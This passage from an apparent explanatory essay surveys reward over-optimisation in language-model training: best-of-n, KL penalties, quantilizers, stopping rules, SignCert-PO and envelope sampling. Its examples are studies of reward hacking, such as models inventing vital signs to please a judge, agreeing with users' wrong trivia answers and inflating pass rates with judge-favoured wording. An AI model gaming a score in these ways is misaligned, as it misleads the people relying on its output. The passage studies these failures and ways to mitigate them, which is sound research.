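The two usual ways of steering a language model by a score both resemble quantilization. Best-of-n draws n answers from the model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The other method trains the model to score higher and penalises it for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

### Where the score comes from

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers learn a score from people's choices. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score r. Its training assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

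1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance is 73%.

This score is a proxy because it predicts which answer raters would pick, and raters can prefer a wrong answer. It is also based on a limited number of comparisons, all between answers from the starting model. As training changes the model, its answers become less like the ones people compared, and the score becomes less reliable. In an experiment by Ono and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing, as the trained model moved further from the starting model.

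The best-known measurement of how optimising against a reward model affects true quality is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained proxy reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. According to the summary in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), the decline was gentler with larger reward models and more training data. The gold model is itself only a proxy for what people want, but researchers can use it to measure the gap between the two scores as often as they like.

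### Keeping the best of n answers

Best-of-n returns one of the n answers it draws, and the chance of drawing a particular answer at least once in n tries is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one. So no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. If hidden harm is never negative, its expected value is at most n times what it would be for a single draw. The same limit applies to a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

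The table compares the two methods on the thousand sales plans.

| n | Chance of a gaming plan, best-of-n | Average score, best-of-n | Average true value, best-of-n | Average true value, quantilizer with q = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 2 | 2% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 100.1 | −14.7 | −15.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 162.5 | −598 | −1,000 |

In this example, best-of-n sampling works best with two draws, but it still does worse than the matching quantilizer because both draws come from the bottom half of the list a quarter of the time. With 100 draws, best-of-n does less harm than the matching quantilizer, because 37% of the time none of the draws is a gaming plan.

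Best-of-n sampling resembles quantilization but was not derived from it. Developers like it because it is simple and leaves the model unchanged. As a side effect, it also limits harm that the reward score doesn't measure.

The right n depends on where the proxy's errors are. The five-output calculation in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, described earlier for its bounded method, also covers best-of-n. For its two proxies, whose largest errors are equal in size, the paper's formula gives these true rewards:

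| n | First proxy | Second proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.000 |

Eight draws is the best choice with the first proxy and close to the worst with the second. The proxy score rises with n in both cases, so it can't be used to tell when n is a bad choice. The first proxy badly overrates two outputs that the starting model produces only 4% of the time, while the second overrates one that the model produces half the time. Before any selection, the first proxy overstates scores by about 0.02 on average and the second by about 0.45. Checking a handful of ordinary outputs would therefore reveal the second proxy's error but would probably miss the first proxy's errors, which are the ones that make a large n dangerous.

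According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found that true quality can follow four courses as best-of-n selection gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. Their method for tuning the strength of selection needs an independent signal of true quality. A developer who has only the proxy can't tell which of the four is happening.

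### A penalty for drifting

Best-of-n pays for its extra draws every time someone asks a question. Training pays once, by changing the model so that high-scoring answers come at the first attempt. The usual safeguard is a penalty based on KL divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. Training then aims for the highest value of

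average reward − λ × KL divergence.

The exact solution is the exp(r/λ) rule from Gans, given earlier. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point, where its outputs resemble those the reward model was trained to score.

Limiting KL divergence, like quantilization, restricts how far a model can depart from its existing behaviour. A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, whereas KL divergence is an average over the model's answers. A model can therefore make one answer enormously more likely with little increase in KL divergence, provided that answer remains rare and the probabilities of the others barely change.

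A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 from its base and a chi-squared divergence of 9. Chi-squared divergence is another measure of drift, which averages the square of each answer's proportional change and so gives large changes more weight. The table shows the highest possible probability of a disaster if a model could do anything within each of these limits.

| Limit | Disaster that starts at 1% | Disaster that starts at one in a million |
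|---|---|---|
| No answer more than 10 times as likely | 10% | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | 31% | 0.3% |
| KL divergence of 2.3 | 64% | 20% |

For very rare disasters, then, the same amount of drift can be 20,000 times as dangerous under a KL limit as under the quantilizer's.

A quantilizer uses only the ranking of plans, but weighting by exp(r/λ) also depends on the size of their scores, so a plan scoring 200 gets a far bigger boost than one scoring 98. In the thousand-plan example, this weighting makes the average true value worse than the salesperson's usual habits would, whatever the value of λ. With λ = 100, the chance of a gaming plan is 4.2% and the average true value is 12.6, compared with 38.5 for the habits alone. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has ten times the KL divergence from those habits, yet it selects a gaming plan only 2% of the time and averages 52.5.

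Capping the score helps, which is a small point in favour of Simon's flat pay-off. If the dashboard counted every score above 98 as 98, the best λ would give 40.8, slightly better than habit but still well below the quantilizer's result.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

The KL penalty is weakest when the proxy's errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty does not solve the problem of over-optimising the proxy in that case.

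A model can get an excellent score and a negligible KL penalty without improving at all. Suppose one answer in a trillion triggers a bug that overstates its score by a million points. If training makes the model give that answer once in 1,000 replies and changes nothing else, its average score rises by 1,000 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. If instead one answer in 10¹⁸ overstates its score by a billion points, giving it once in 100,000 replies raises the average by 10,000 points, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. With rarer, larger errors like this, the score can rise more while the model drifts less, and users get almost exactly the same answers as before.

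This does not work if the errors follow a bell curve. A one-in-a-trillion error is then only about seven standard deviations from the mean, so raising the average score by even one standard deviation would mean giving such answers about 14% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 3.5. A quantilizer is safe with either kind of error. With q = 0.01, it would give the one-in-a-trillion answer at most once in ten billion replies.

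*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a simple bound for scores with a fixed range, which can't contain extremely large errors. If the amount by which the score overstates the true reward always lies within a range of width M, its average can't change by more than M × √(KL/2). When the score and the true reward both run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2, so a KL divergence of 0.02 allows the average overstatement to change by at most 0.2.

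This works only for small drifts, and training often drifts a long way. In one summarisation experiment by Ono and colleagues, true quality peaked at a KL divergence of about 100. The bound there is about 14, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 1. Best-of-n drifts much less. Its KL divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten draws and 3.6 for a hundred, according to a result from Beirami and colleagues (2025) used in the same paper on optimising scores. Best-of-n would need more than 10⁴³ draws to drift as far as the summarisation model did.

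A stricter penalty is one possible response. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on the method in *Correlated Proxies*, which penalises an agent for visiting unusual states and actions. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have some correlation r during ordinary behaviour, and train the agent for the worst true reward that fits. With the proxy rescaled to an ordinary average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the agent maximises

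r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is its average proxy reward and χ² is its chi-squared divergence from ordinary behaviour. If r is 1, the penalty disappears. If r is 0.6, the proxy gets a weight of 0.6 and the penalty a weight of 0.8.

Taylor also justified quantilizers as a way to plan for the worst hidden error, but this method comes from robust optimisation, an older field that deals with uncertain quantities in planning. Liu and colleagues tested it on five tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and the training of a language model. It beat the earlier method on worst-case reward, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the new method trains for worst-case reward. On true reward, it was only competitive with the earlier method.

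Both methods measure drift with a neural network that estimates how much more often the agent visits each situation than the reference policy does. The earlier method trained this network too little, and its agents still entered situations that the reference policy rarely or never visited. Training the network for longer reduced this without changing the penalty.

### How much pressure is right?

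If true quality rises and then falls during training, the simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. Karwowski and colleagues worked out when to stop without seeing the true reward. They first measured how common the problem is in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. They made proxies by blending the true reward with an unrelated one, then gradually increased the optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it does not show how often real proxies fail.

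They explain this geometrically, describing an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state. All possible behaviours form a solid with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to a direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid raises both at first. When the agent reaches a side, it has to move along it, and the direction that most increases the proxy may then lower the true reward.

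The stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. The agent stops once the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the rate for moving straight towards the proxy. If θ is 30 degrees, the agent stops when the gain falls below half that rate. Until then, the agent's score is still improving on every possible true reward within θ of the proxy.

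The rule prevented every fall in the true reward in the experiments, but it lost on average between 10% and 44% of the available reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It stops optimisation as soon as any one of the possible true rewards would start to fall, even though most of the others would keep rising. The rule also relies on an estimate of the angle θ. If the true angle is larger than the estimate, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops.

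Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more general case for limiting optimisation pressure. They study agents that know their environment and maximise a fixed proxy for how things turn out. Their first theorem shows that such an agent is safe only if the proxy contains at least d/p bits of information about people's preferences. Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and d is large when pursuing an arbitrary goal would leave the world far below the safe level.

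With p at one in a million, a safe level of 0.5 and a level of 0.01 for an arbitrary goal, the theorem requires about 2.3 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which seems achievable, so the paper's pessimistic conclusion depends on the real quantities being far more extreme. Its example is a coding agent for which describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer would have to provide for millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, but the values of different groups remain unrelated.

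A further theorem in the paper, Goldilocks' Law, covers agents that start from an even mixture of the policies that look best beforehand and are held near that mixture by a KL penalty. However few bits of information the designer can supply, there is some proxy that contains no more than that, and some level of optimisation pressure above zero, for which the agent does better than the best policy chosen without that information. The only condition is that some policies in the mixture might turn out better than others. Even a weak hint about which are better then helps, as long as the agent follows it only mildly.

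Together, the theorems describe a middle level of capability that gives better results than either no capability or full capability, but they don't help a developer find it. Goldilocks' Law states that a suitable proxy exists, though the one a developer has may not be suitable; in the thousand-plan example, no value of λ is useful with the dashboard score. Marklund and colleagues cite Taylor's quantilizers among earlier proposals for limiting optimisation, but the limit they analyse is a KL penalty. They name that penalty and early stopping as the two usual ways to limit a system in practice.

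### Distrusting the score, or repairing it

The other approach is to reduce the errors in the score, which none of these limits does. Two sets of tests from 2026 show how much this can help.

Ono and colleagues note that training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of a group of answers to the same prompt, and less likely if it scores below. A reward model does most damage when it puts an answer on the wrong side of that average. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer, Δ, that would move an answer across the average. It then multiplies the answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. With ε at 0.2, an answer with a Δ of 0.5 keeps 60% of its influence. An answer with a Δ of 0.1 gets a weight of −1, which reverses its effect on training.

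The tests used a gold model, as Gao and colleagues did. The table gives the percentage of answers that the gold model scored higher than a human-written answer.

| Task and model | Before training | Standard training | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
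| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, a general benchmark for language models, standard training made both models worse, while SignCert-PO improved them. On summaries, SignCert-PO was far ahead with the smallest model but made no difference with Qwen2.5 1.5B, where a rival method reached 78.3%.

SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty. With a very small penalty, true quality collapsed under both standard training and SignCert-PO. Stopping standard training at its peak would have helped, but that peak was still lower than SignCert-PO's final result. The researchers used the gold model's evaluations to choose the settings for every method in the table. Developers who have only the proxy could not do that, and might get less from each method.

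Repairing the judge before training begins is more direct. It is hard to know which outputs experts should check, because a judge can correctly score nearly everything a model ordinarily writes. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose checking the kinds of outputs that optimisation would produce. In their method, envelope sampling, they first optimise a model against the faulty judge, then sample its outputs with extra weight on the rarer ones, and have experts check the sample.

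In the main test, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an AI judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs such as blood pressure, even when the model had made them up. Another AI system then rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing only eight notes with reference scores. When the eight were ordinary notes, training against the revised judge raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%, and overall quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the eight came from envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0% and quality rose slightly to 0.658. The reference scores came from a stronger language model, not from physicians, so the test shows agreement with that model rather than medical quality.

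A second test shows why ordinary samples are a poor guide. A model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the researchers told the judge to reward agreement with the user. Optimising against this judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. After 256 checks on ordinary answers, optimisation still produced an error rate above 33%, compared with 2.1% after 256 checks chosen by envelope sampling. Checking every possible answer took 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 without it.

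The sales director who checks 20 ordinary plans and finds nothing wrong makes the same mistake as the first group of checkers. Envelope sampling uses strong optimisation to find the plans that game the score during testing. This is almost the opposite of quantilization, which assumes that nobody knows where the errors are and spreads the risk. Envelope sampling relies on the judge being roughly right to begin with, which developers usually can't verify.

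Rewriting a prompt can also exploit a judge, without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a working system in which a rewritten prompt raised one of the judge's pass rates from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. Limiting how many words a developer may change would offer little protection, because a short instruction can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

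### Good enough on one score, as high as possible on another

Only one of these methods is based directly on satisficing. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea from Simon's 1956 paper to models that have to meet several standards at once. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds. At each step as the model writes, SITAlign considers ten possible next words or word fragments, estimates how each would affect the final scores, and adjusts their probabilities. A KL penalty keeps the adjusted probabilities close to the original model's.

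The case for a threshold is that raising a score beyond some point may no longer matter. On a harmlessness score that ran from −36 to 0, GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so raising the score further could help only with the remaining few. In a test on safety questions, also judged by GPT-4, SITAlign's rate of winning or tying on helpfulness was 22.3% better than that of a leading method that maximises a weighted mixture of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The other method did better on harmlessness, as expected, since SITAlign was set to reach only a 50% rate there.

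The thresholds apply to the expected score rather than to each answer, so some answers can fall below the line if others make up for them. A score of −12 also has no meaning on its own, because a reward model that learns from comparisons is trained only on differences between answers to the same prompt. The same score may therefore stand for different levels of harm on different prompts.

SITAlign satisfices only on the secondary scores. Once an answer meets the harmlessness threshold, the optimisation pressure shifts to helpfulness, where an answer that merely sounds helpful can still be chosen. The paper leaves open whether satisficing can reduce the over-optimisation of rewards. Its experiments compared methods at fixed settings and did not test whether true quality falls as optimisation pressure increases.
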